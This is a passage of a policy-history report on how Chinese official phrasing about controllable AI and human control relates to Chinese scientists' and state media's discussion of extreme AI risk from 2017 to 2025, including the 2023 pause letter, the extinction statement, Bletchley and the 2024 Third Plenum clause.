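Xi's part in this is smaller than the phrase "leader's text" implies. On the day of the speech, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson summarized the Initiative's core components. The summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), extends the older phrase to "secure, reliable, controllable and equitable" but omits "always under human control". IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) reports that the internet regulator released the Initiative. In 2023, human control was one clause in a state document that Xi had announced, and the ministry did not think it important enough to include in a summary. Qi's *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (2026) reports that Xi himself stressed human control in his July 2026 speech.

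Even so, the endorsement gave the phrase more standing. Before October 2023, scholars who quoted it were quoting non-binding norms written by one ministry's advisers. Afterward they could quote an initiative from Xi, and editors would have found it awkward to object to the aim. The endorsement probably did little to change what scientists were allowed to say, given what they had already published.

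The Initiative also addressed the phrase to all countries, whereas the committee had addressed it to people and organizations working with AI. A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, and China signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan considers this significant but not conclusive, because Chinese officials also feared being shut out of international rule-making and so had reason to sign regardless of what they thought about the risks.

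The Initiative's opening paragraph may be more useful to an author than the clause on human control. It describes AI's risks as unpredictable and says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity", though the Chinese word translated as "future" (命运) is closer to "fate". Some writers copy from this paragraph directly. China Social Science Network's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024) opens with three of its sentences, unchanged, and then credits Xi with contributing Chinese wisdom to the problem, but a writer who believed that AI might kill everyone could open with the same three sentences.

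### Where the official wording ends

A writer can use an official phrase to protect an argument. The writer starts with an aim the leadership has approved, such as keeping AI controllable, then describes a threat to it and proposes a remedy. Critics can dispute the threat or the remedy but not the aim.

In three examples, Chinese experts do something like this, but they borrow official language more loosely instead of opening with one of the two phrases. The examples are therefore better evidence of the general technique than evidence that these two phrases are especially effective.

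On October 26, 2018, five days before the Politburo session, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences addressed the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) opens with Xi's interest in AI and a letter in which Xi had praised its benefits for the economy, public services and city management. The official wording Tan quotes does not mention danger.

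Tan then tells the legislators in his introduction that opinion on AI divides into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". People in the devil camp think AI is a major threat to human beings, more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and might set off a third world war. Tan does not adopt this view. He says general AI is still in its starting phase, although he lists "loss of control over security" among the social problems AI might cause. His opening names the State Council's 2017 plan but does not quote its phrase about risk. He seems not to have needed the phrase, since he had named Xi at the start and attributed the frightening claims to others.

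The 2021 paper by Gao and Huang Tiejun came out of a state-funded project with "independent and controllable" AI in its title. The official wording appears only in that title, and the scientists added the intelligence explosion themselves. The project was about Chinese control of AI, but "controllable" can also mean under human control, and that double meaning probably helped them write about the latter.

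In *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, a companion article from the same project, Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) reviewed problems such as machine rights, declining social trust and legal responsibility, and recommended extending regulation in stages as the technology advances. Their own addition, which the project's title does not mention, was to recommend "relatively ample" room for public speech, so that everyone with a stake could join public discussion of AI safety. They may have thought existing limits were too tight, or may only have wanted wider consultation.

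Tsinghua University's draft policy report *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* has the "Chinese solution", a stock description of Xi's Initiative, in its title. Its table of key issues for the next three to five years, compiled from experts' remarks at open and closed academic meetings, includes an entry with the official-sounding label "safe and trustworthy". According to the report, people will not agree on a definition soon. The report distinguishes risks to human survival from ordinary risks, and risks that come from an AI system itself from risks that the system enables. The label is conventional, but the risk to human survival goes beyond it. The report lists that risk as a category without claiming that it is likely.

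Only the 2021 paper by Gao and Huang argues for extreme risk in its authors' own voice.

### Whether the phrases are too vague to matter

A skeptic could reply that these phrases are too vague to authorize discussion of any particular topic. If "controllable" covers chips, censorship and privacy, quoting it should offer little protection to someone writing about extinction. The skeptic would add that officials mostly have national security in mind.

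The dates give the first point some support. The State Council endorsed "safe, reliable and controllable" in July 2017, and Xi did so in October 2018. If the phrase had encouraged people to discuss loss of control, warnings should have become more common after that. Yet on Zhihu, the fear of machines overtaking people was particularly common before 2018. Evidence from one platform is weak, but there is no sign that the phrase started a discussion.

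National security also explains a good deal of the official language. Much of the Global AI Governance Initiative concerns sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, and opposition to foreign governments that block supply chains or manipulate public opinion. But national security explains "always under human control" less well. "Controllable" doesn't specify who has control, which could be the Party, a company or China as a whole. The newer phrase specifies humans, and an official worried about imported chips has little reason to choose it.

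The phrases may also refer to preserving people's judgment and power as they come to rely on AI, a concern separate from national security and runaway machines. Arcesati points to an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published in July 2026. She thinks that, taken at face value, it suggests the Party is moving toward a broad idea of human control that includes this concern.

Both phrases are too vague to be good evidence of what leaders believe, but their vagueness can help an author who wants to write about superintelligence. The author can read a general demand for human control as covering superintelligence, which would not be possible with a precise rule that users must be able to quit a chatbot.

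The 2021 norms went further and invited people to start or join discussions of AI ethics, provided they neither underestimated nor exaggerated the risks. That condition could help an official dismiss a warning about extinction as exaggerated or help a scientist defend it. The committee that wrote the norms is responsible for interpreting them, and its chair signed such a warning.

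## Chinese coverage of the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

By the time Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, Chinese newspapers had been reporting foreign warnings about uncontrollable AI for more than six months. Two public statements prompted much of this coverage. In March, an open letter called for laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese leaders were also beginning to comment on AI risk during those months.

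### The order of events in 2023

| Date | Scientists and press | Party and state |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | | The science minister comments on ChatGPT |
| March 29–30 | The pause letter reaches Chinese readers | |
| April 3 | A state newspaper supports a pause | |
| April 11 | | The internet regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| April 28 | | The Politburo mentions general AI and its risks |
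| May 12 | A Shanghai newspaper interviews a Chinese signatory | |
| May 30 | The extinction statement appears | The National Security Commission mentions AI |
| June | The Beijing Academy of AI hosts a safety forum | |
| July 18 | Zeng Yi warns the UN Security Council of extinction | China's ambassador speaks of a "runaway wild horse" |
| October | Chinese and foreign scientists publish a paper on extreme risks and hold their first dialogue | Xi announces the Initiative |
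| November 1 | | China signs the Bletchley Declaration |

The February comment had little to do with loss of control. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reports that science ministry officials promised strong support for AI at a press conference, and that the minister, Wang Zhigang, wondered how to deal with ChatGPT ethically while promoting development.

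The Politburo's remark in April carried far more authority but was very short. In the published summary of a meeting on the economy, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI (通用人工智能), foster innovation and guard against risks. The Chinese term can mean AGI or just general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Politburo did not specify the risks.

### How the pause letter reached Chinese readers

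The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, but Chinese outlets date its release to March 29. Late that evening, 不二如是 (2023) posted the English text on a Chinese programming forum, in a thread also titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and asked for volunteers to translate it. The thread had 2,809 views and four replies at one count.

By 10:21 the next morning, the technology site Chuangtoutiao had published a full Chinese translation, apparently done in a hurry. The translator rendered the "intelligence" of AI systems as 情报, which means the intelligence that spies collect. But the site kept the signatories' question about whether people should risk losing control of civilization, and their politically awkward line that nobody should delegate such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

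At least one WeChat article used Musk's name in its headline to attract readers. Redian News reposted it as *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信*, which means roughly "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further! Musk leads a thousand people in signing a joint letter".

The letter also brought the word *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") into Chinese coverage. Its signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" among laboratories. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, took up the phrase and concluded that AI research might indeed have fallen into a *shikong* race. In this usage, companies have lost control of their competition, rather than of an AI system that nobody can stop. The signatories raised that second problem separately, by asking whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. *Global Times* quoted the question on March 30.

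### State newspapers on both sides

That *Global Times* article was mainly about Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, who had rejected the letter on Weibo the same day. Liu (2023) reported his post in the *China Daily* article *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*. Zhou thought that it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, and that failing to develop such models would be the biggest security risk. *Global Times* also quoted Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher in Shanghai, who opposed any halt on the grounds that human civilization should be able to move forward.

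In Hong Kong, Jiang reported another part of Zhou's post in the South China Morning Post article *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause*. Zhou predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species", and admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring. Liu omitted the prediction, and *Global Times* reduced it to a remark that something beyond human imagination had happened in GPT's evolution. The mainland papers therefore made Zhou sound calmer about AI than he was. This may have been caution, but a business reporter could also have considered the prediction too far-fetched to report.

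Four days later *China Daily* took the opposite side in an unsigned opinion column, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). It argued that it was time to press a "suspension button" on giant AI systems, and that only a pause would keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. According to the caption of the photograph above the column, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

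*Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, was nearly as supportive. Gong (2023), in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, thought the letter's spirit was correct, while conceding that critics found it too concerned with hypothetical, long-term risks. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and Gong replied that this point had arrived.

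Others thought a pause was impractical. A columnist for Shanghai Daily argued that one letter could not halt a technology so deeply embedded in economics and politics. The columnist quoted a sociologist surnamed Gu, who thought that humans, as carbon-based life, would create silicon-based life and that this was probably part of natural evolution. A Zhihu user had found much the same idea comforting in 2014.

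All of these articles rank low in the Party's hierarchy of texts. They were also in English, and a state newspaper may support a pause partly to look responsible to foreign readers. Chinese-language newspaper articles are better evidence of what editors thought they could tell domestic readers.

### A full page in Shanghai

On May 12, Wenhui Bao, a Party-controlled daily in Shanghai, gave a full page to the pause letter and to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. The reporter, Shen Qiusha, wrote that Hinton's departure had deepened people's worry about whether AI itself was already out of control (失控).

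Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Shen in an interview that he had signed the letter because generative AI was developing fast enough to turn potential risks into real ones within weeks, while companies rushed to build large models and few people discussed how to prevent harm. He considered a six-month pause necessary but too short. He also thought the threat from AI was as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

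Zeng called the models of 2023 information-processing tools that only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, and he did not claim they were about to outwit humans. He objected to giving them responsibilities that only people can bear. When Shen asked whether humans could always keep AI as a tool, Zeng replied that they had no choice but to try, through safety frameworks, testing and responsible deployment.

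Liang Zheng, a vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, was less worried. He described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time it does, acting is often too late or too expensive. He thought people had escaped this dilemma many times by adapting. Manufacturers, for example, fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still adding airbags a century later. Liang admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but pointed out that China had published draft rules within months of ChatGPT's release.

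His own institute featured the opposite view that month in *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who sat on the institute's academic committee, said he had asked Microsoft whether its system was pursuing its own internal goals, and that the company had no idea.

A third expert on the *Wenhui Bao* page, Zhang Weiqiang, worked for RealAI, the security company whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo. He denied that language models' false statements were signs of self-awareness and attributed them to technical defects, which RealAI sells tests for. He also warned that even developers could not accurately predict their models' output.

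Shen's page is substantive debate, since the experts gave reasons and disagreed with each other. But she softened the letter by telling readers that its signatories feared AI would dissolve the meaning of human existence and were not worried about it soon surpassing human intelligence, even though she had paraphrased their question about nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace people a few lines earlier.

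Shen wrote two weeks after the Politburo meeting but did not mention it. She cited one official document, the internet regulator's draft of April 11, which was about reliable training data, labels for AI-generated content and liability for harm.

### Other signatories and a survey

Huang Tiejun, whose Beijing Academy of AI hosted the safety forum in June, also signed the pause letter, according to Logogram. He had been hopeful about a "superbrain" since 2015 and apparently saw no contradiction between that hope and signing. In a mid-2025 interview, he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram considers implausible, but he also said he preferred speeding up work on defenses to slowing down work on AI.

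Less famous signatories gave their reasons in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One, surnamed Cai, thought people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew them and could not simply pray that it would remain compassionate. He proposed using the time to evolve with AI "side by side in the metaverse" and coach it to be good. Another, surnamed Zhang, disagreed with parts of the letter but wanted big companies to coordinate their work. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, focused on homework and exams.

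Zeng's research centers put the pause to 566 people in an online questionnaire that closed on April 4. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), Zeng and his colleagues reported an almost even split:

- 33.0 percent supported a pause, including 5.7 percent who wanted to pause all research on large models.
- 30.6 percent opposed one.
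- 29.5 percent did not believe a pause would be effective.

Far more respondents, 90.8 percent, wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model that serves the public. Among respondents who worked on large models, 45.7 percent opposed the pause, but 81.4 percent favored the framework. Supporters of a pause gave reasons ranging from unemployment to the enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world. But 86 percent of all respondents expected the models to have a positive effect on society.

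A signatory of the letter ran this survey, and 85 percent of the respondents had already tried large models, so it is weak evidence of general Chinese opinion. It is better evidence that people with some interest in AI knew the extreme arguments within a week and felt able to repeat them.

This material shows less suspicion of Western motives than one might expect. Some of the survey's respondents did dismiss the call for a pause as "just a show", but Zhou considered whether a moratorium would hinder China's own models and decided it would not. Shen criticized OpenAI for refusing to slow down despite knowing the risks. Anonymous Weibo and Zhihu users may well have been more cynical than the people newspapers quoted.

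### Two statements on May 30

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement on May 30. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories call reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The pause letter had covered propaganda, jobs and much else, so a signatory could have been worried about any of several things, but the new statement was only about extinction.

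Chinese coverage again led with famous foreigners. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, for instance, headlined its brief item *OpenAI CEO and 350 other AI industry professionals sign an open letter* (2023). TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) focused more on the Chinese signatories. It counted three experts from Chinese institutions among more than 370 signatories: Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, ran Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Zhan was an assistant professor at Tsinghua. TechNode did not list Huang Tiejun or Andrew Yao.

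On the same day in Beijing, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. The meeting called for better *anquan* governance of network data and AI, and the pairing with data suggests that *anquan* here meant at least partly security.

The extinction statement and the meeting of the commission chaired by Xi shared the date of May 30, but neither could easily have caused the other. May 30 began in San Francisco at 3 p.m. Beijing time, which left the commission too little time to set its agenda in response. The Chinese signatories had to sign before the statement was published, so they were probably not reacting to the meeting. Most likely, both groups were responding to the six months they had spent watching ChatGPT.

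Zeng defended both statements in a June 4 *Global Times* article, which his center republished as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). He distinguished two ways AI could threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources. He was more concerned about the short-term threat, which does not require AGI. An AI system that does not understand life and death could make a lethal error without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time. It could also inflame hostility between groups, control autonomous weapons or be used by someone malicious.

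Zeng was much more explicit about extinction here than in *Wenhui Bao*. One reason may be that he was now writing in English, and another may be that the extinction statement had appeared in between. He also took care to sound loyal to official aims. He wrote repeatedly that controlling risk serves the "steady and healthy development" of AI, and "healthy development" is a phrase from the State Council's 2017 plan. He did not mention the Politburo or the National Security Commission, although the commission's meeting five days earlier would have supported his case.

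### From the Security Council to Bletchley

The UN Security Council discussed AI on July 18. Zeng, a Chinese scientist, told the council that there was a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *Global Times* ran an article by him on AI and international peace the next day. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also spoke at the meeting and said he wanted to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

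The horse is a common Chinese image for something out of control, and it is milder than talk of extinction. *Wenhui Bao* had used a related image in May, when Liang called the draft regulations a bridle (笼头) on generative AI. Zhang's speech therefore gave Chinese editors an official's statement of a worry they had already printed in stronger terms.

In October, Yao and Xue Lan joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as coauthors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Sheehan quotes its warning that unchecked AI could lead to "large-scale loss of life" and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Unlike the May statement, the paper proposed remedies. It set out the technical research that safety would require and asked major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on that research.

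At least two members of the expert committee whose wording Xi's Initiative borrowed, Xue and Zeng, warned publicly of human extinction in 2023. The paper could hardly have been a response to the Initiative, because the two came out in the same month and scientists in several countries wrote the paper together.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Bengio and Russell, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports their warning that, without coordinated global action, uncontrolled development of frontier AI (the most capable models) could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. Besides Yao, three prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the joint statement. The same four conveners signed another declaration in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua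 University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

China's government joined the discussion on November 1, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In his speech there, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui emphasized keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries more representation, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments promised to continue research on frontier AI safety. Signing committed China to very little because the declaration contained no new obligations.

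### Whether coverage or official cue came first

Chinese sites published the pause letter within about a day of its release in the spring of 2023, and *China Daily* endorsed a pause 25 days before the Politburo mentioned general AI. Nobody in Beijing could have prepared instructions for a letter that did not yet exist, though an internal circular might explain a lead of that length in other cases. Editors may have had general guidance on ChatGPT, and they would have known from the science minister's comments in February that ethics was a safe topic. But *China Daily* printed Zhou's dismissal of the letter and then its own call for a pause within the same week, which suggests that its editors were not following a single line.

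The meetings in April and May may still have reassured people. An editor who had read the Politburo's summary could have printed Zeng's interview with less anxiety, and Shen would have had no need to mention the summary. Her page and Zeng's article show only that neither of them openly relied on the meetings.

By the autumn, officials were following Xi's lead. Wu raised human control at Bletchley two weeks after Xi endorsed "always under human control". A vice minister was bound to repeat the leader's initiative, so his speech is weak evidence of what he personally feared. More senior officials also raised human control in 2024. Premier Li Qiang discussed it at Davos in January, along with "red lines" that AI must not cross, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, made it part of his own formula that spring.

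The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that scientists also influenced the government. In its account, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry in the late 2010s, and prominent Chinese figures then legitimized AI safety as a possible policy priority, though one below economic growth, by signing the extinction statement and attending Bletchley. The dates fit this account, but Bletchley is an awkward example because the Chinese government had already decided to send a vice minister there, so it must have considered the subject legitimate enough to do so.

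Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the seven months before October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six. Xi's endorsement may have encouraged some of the later work, but papers take months to write, so researchers must have started many of those published early in the second period before he spoke. Concordia AI counted only studies of large models and of AI for science, so part of the increase may have come from Chinese researchers having more large models to study.

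## The Third Plenum's call for an AI safety supervision system, July 2024

Most of China's official statements on AI risk in 2023 were either meant for foreign audiences or took up a few words in the summary of a meeting. In July 2024 the Central Committee put AI *anquan* into a binding decision at its Third Plenum, held in Beijing from July 15 to 18. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the 50-page Decision, with a deadline of 2029. The measure on AI safety is twelve characters long:

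- **Chinese:** 建立人工智能安全监管制度
- **Official English translation:** "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"
- **Sheehan's more literal version:** "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system"

The official translators chose "oversight" for 监管 (*jianguan*), which covers both supervision and regulation, so the Chinese suggests binding rules for companies slightly more strongly than the English. Both versions use "safety" for *anquan*, but other translators have been less consistent. In its translation of a Party study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, the Washington research organization CSIS renders the same Chinese phrase as "regulatory system for AI safety" in a heading and "AI security regulatory system" in the first line below it.

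### Where the clause appears

The clause comes at the end of item 51 of 60, in the Decision's part on national security. In the official English text, the item first covers emergency response and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, and in its last sentence cybersecurity and AI.

Sheehan infers that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters or epidemics. He is confident that it did not mean chatbots giving politically unwelcome answers, because the Decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, interprets the placement similarly.

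The placement is good evidence that leaders did not see AI *anquan* as just another part of censorship, but weaker evidence that they feared a catastrophe. Food inspectors mostly deal with small, frequent failures, and the drafters paired AI with cybersecurity rather than with biological hazards. The National Security Commission had similarly paired AI with network data in May 2023, and the Decision's wording could have come largely from the Commission's request.

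China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) cites the clause as clear evidence that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, although the Decision gave few specifics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* also describes the wording as vague.

### Two official explanations

The study guide that CSIS translated came from two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department. The guide's answer to question 97 says China needs a supervision system for AI because AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe on privacy and challenge the norms of international relations.

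Sheehan points out that these are not the frontier risks that Western researchers usually discuss. But the State Council had named the same four problems, in the same order, in its 2017 plan. The guide probably reuses an approved sentence, so the list is weak evidence of what worried anyone in 2024.

The answer also describes large models as a breakthrough in general AI. It says regulators should assess risks that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预料), and it rejects growth at the expense of *anquan*. It cites Britain's AI Safety Summit, American standards and European rules as precedents. Its summary of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative omits the phrase "always under human control". The answer never mentions loss of control, though a reader could interpret it as covering that risk.

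An article in the *People's Daily* in the following weeks came closer to addressing loss of control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies its author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province. According to Sheehan, the official stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". "Controllability" here is a property of the AI system, which is the sense relevant to loss of control.

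As a signed article, it has less authority than the study guide. The three texts therefore gave later writers different things to cite:

| Text | Authority | What a later writer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| The clause | Central Committee decision | China has decided to supervise AI *anquan*, and only the method is open |
| The study guide | Party publishers explaining the Decision | Regulators should act before harm occurs, even against risks that are hard to foresee |
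| The *People's Daily* article | One official's signed view | Research on keeping general-purpose models controllable helps carry out the Decision |

None of these texts supports a claim that the Party expected AI to escape human control.

### What scientists were saying before the plenum

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, five months after the first. They issued a joint statement on red lines for developers of frontier AI. Its signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of large models. Singer and colleagues describe the statements from these dialogues as warnings of existential risk from rogue AI systems or from people who misuse AI.

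Premier Li Qiang had used the phrase "red lines" at Davos in January, so it was already politically safe. His use of it does not explain the meeting, because the scientists had begun their dialogue before he spoke.

At a summit in Seoul in May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures.

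State media were also covering AI safety before the plenum, though often in a milder sense. In *Generative AI safety prioritized*, a June 28 *China Daily* report, Fan and Zhang (2024) covered a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian where experts and entrepreneurs wanted more effort to ensure that AI is applied safely. The first person they cited, the economist Zhu Min, was talking about the use of large language models in industry.

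Scientists were much blunter at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened in Shanghai on July 4. Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was no question about it. He and Zhou Bowen, in his first public appearance as director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that researchers urgently needed to shift their efforts toward safety.

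Gao Wen disagreed about the urgency and described AGI as a distant possibility. This view was compatible with his 2021 paper, since AGI could be both very dangerous and a long way off. If he was right that it was a long way off, there was less reason to move researchers to safety work immediately.

At the conference, Zhou's laboratory also released a report written with a group of policy advisers. Xue Lan was the lead drafter. The report treats AI safety as a global public good and proposes that governments pay for tools such as risk assessments and share them through international networks.

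This substantive debate took place in public at China's most prominent AI conference eleven days before the plenum began, so Yao was evidently able to warn of human extinction without waiting for a Central Committee decision.

### How a scientist's concern can reach a Party text

Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China. In outline, an idea could travel like this:

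1. **A scientist raises a concern.** Gao did so in his 2021 paper, and Yao and Zeng Yi did so in the international statements of 2023.
2. **The scientist or a colleague joins an advisory body.** Xue and Zeng both sat on the science ministry's expert committee, and Xue also advises the State Council.
3. **The advisers put the concern into official language.** A ministry can publish the result as a set of norms, as the science ministry did in 2021.
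4. **Drafters of a higher-ranking text gather proposals.** In the Third Plenum's Decision, the Central Committee promises to incorporate "the views of experts" when it designs reforms.
5. **Leaders approve a short version.** Officials and scholars then have to work out what it requires, which gives the advisers another chance to influence policy.

There is good evidence that this happened with Xi's 2023 Initiative, which reused long strings of the committee's wording. The evidence for the 2024 clause is much weaker. "Establish an AI safety supervision system" is ordinary administrative language that any regulator could have written, so it cannot be traced to particular scientists.

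According to the plenum's communiqué, some of the experts and scholars who were delegates to the 2022 Party Congress sat in on the meeting. The communiqué does not name them, and they probably arrived too late to add much, since the Central Committee was already discussing a draft. Xi briefed members on the drafting on behalf of the Politburo in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. The debate at WAIC probably also came too late to be the source of the clause. The dialogue in March is a slightly better candidate.

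The idea could also have come from other experts. In March 2024 a group of scholars published a draft AI law. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, summarizes its provisions for supervision, penalties and special attention to "critical AI". The Plenum's call for a supervision system resembles that draft at least as closely as it resembles a warning about a new species. Foreign governments may also have influenced the Plenum's call, since the study guide names the American, European and British efforts. The National Security Commission had asked for something similar a year earlier.

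Most likely, scientists helped make it credible to list AI among public dangers, and officials concerned with security wrote the sentence. But this is mostly an inference from who advised whom and when, and nobody has published evidence that a particular scientist's warning reached the drafters.

### Commentary after the plenum

In August 2024, Xue and a Tsinghua colleague, Wang Jingyu, published *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* in a journal of the National Academy of Governance, which trains officials. They recommended more investment in *anquan*, flexible regulation, self-regulation and international cooperation. The article was probably well under way before the plenum met in July, so it is unlikely to have been a response to the clause.

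A clearer response came from two industrial economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) takes its title from the clause and appeared in a journal section devoted to studying the plenum. Zhang and Li considered supervision a necessary response to AI risk, but also a first step toward removing institutional constraints and enabling new economic growth. The government would lead the supervision, with help from markets and social groups.

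Their funding came from a grant, apparently awarded in 2019, for research on global innovation chains. The clause seems to have given scholars from another field a reason to write about AI *anquan*, and they naturally connected it to economic growth. So scholars can write more about AI *anquan* after an official cue without writing more about extreme risk.

Other publications still relied on older official language or older concerns. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published a report on AI risk governance. Its foreword opens with the usual remarks on opportunity and risk, then turns to Xi's 2023 Initiative. That month China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024) attributed public demand for stronger AI oversight to polluted information and the abuse of AI-generated content. Sheehan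 thinks the clause excludes these content problems.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a later report that AGI could lead to loss of control. The think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term, a position close to Gao's at WAIC.

### Safety commitments from Chinese companies

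Official guidance on AI risk became more detailed in September 2024, when TC260 published Framework 1.0. Companies made their own promises in December through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues count 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and conduct safety research. The commitments are voluntary, so they are not the supervision system the Central Committee called for.

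Singer and colleagues regard them as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. This seems to explain their origin better than the plenum does, since Zhipu had already signed the Seoul version in May. Still, the clause gave companies a reason to show that they could regulate themselves before the government regulated them.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Before the plenum, some scientists had begun calling for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. According to Singer and colleagues, some observers took the plenum's clause as a sign that the leadership might support these scientists. Over the next few months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions and websites, hoping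 to become the official institute.

In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The organization debuted publicly as the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name still puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the organizers wanted to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home.

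The Association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff or a separate budget in mid-2025, and the Association's website was only in English. It mainly represented China in discussions with foreign institutes. Some of its members test AI models, but the Association itself does not, and it has no power to supervise companies.

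Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said the Association was set up with government support. Singer and colleagues think the government gave this support mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, although they consider the experts' concern genuine. A document shared at the launch is more explicit about extreme risk than the clause or the study guide. It calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to give early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version contains the same warning, so the warning was not meant only for foreign readers.

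At WAIC in July 2025, the Association hosted what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the conference's first plenary on AI safety. The head of a center under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, spoke there. The speech fits Singer and colleagues' suggestion that the commission may be the Association's backer in government.

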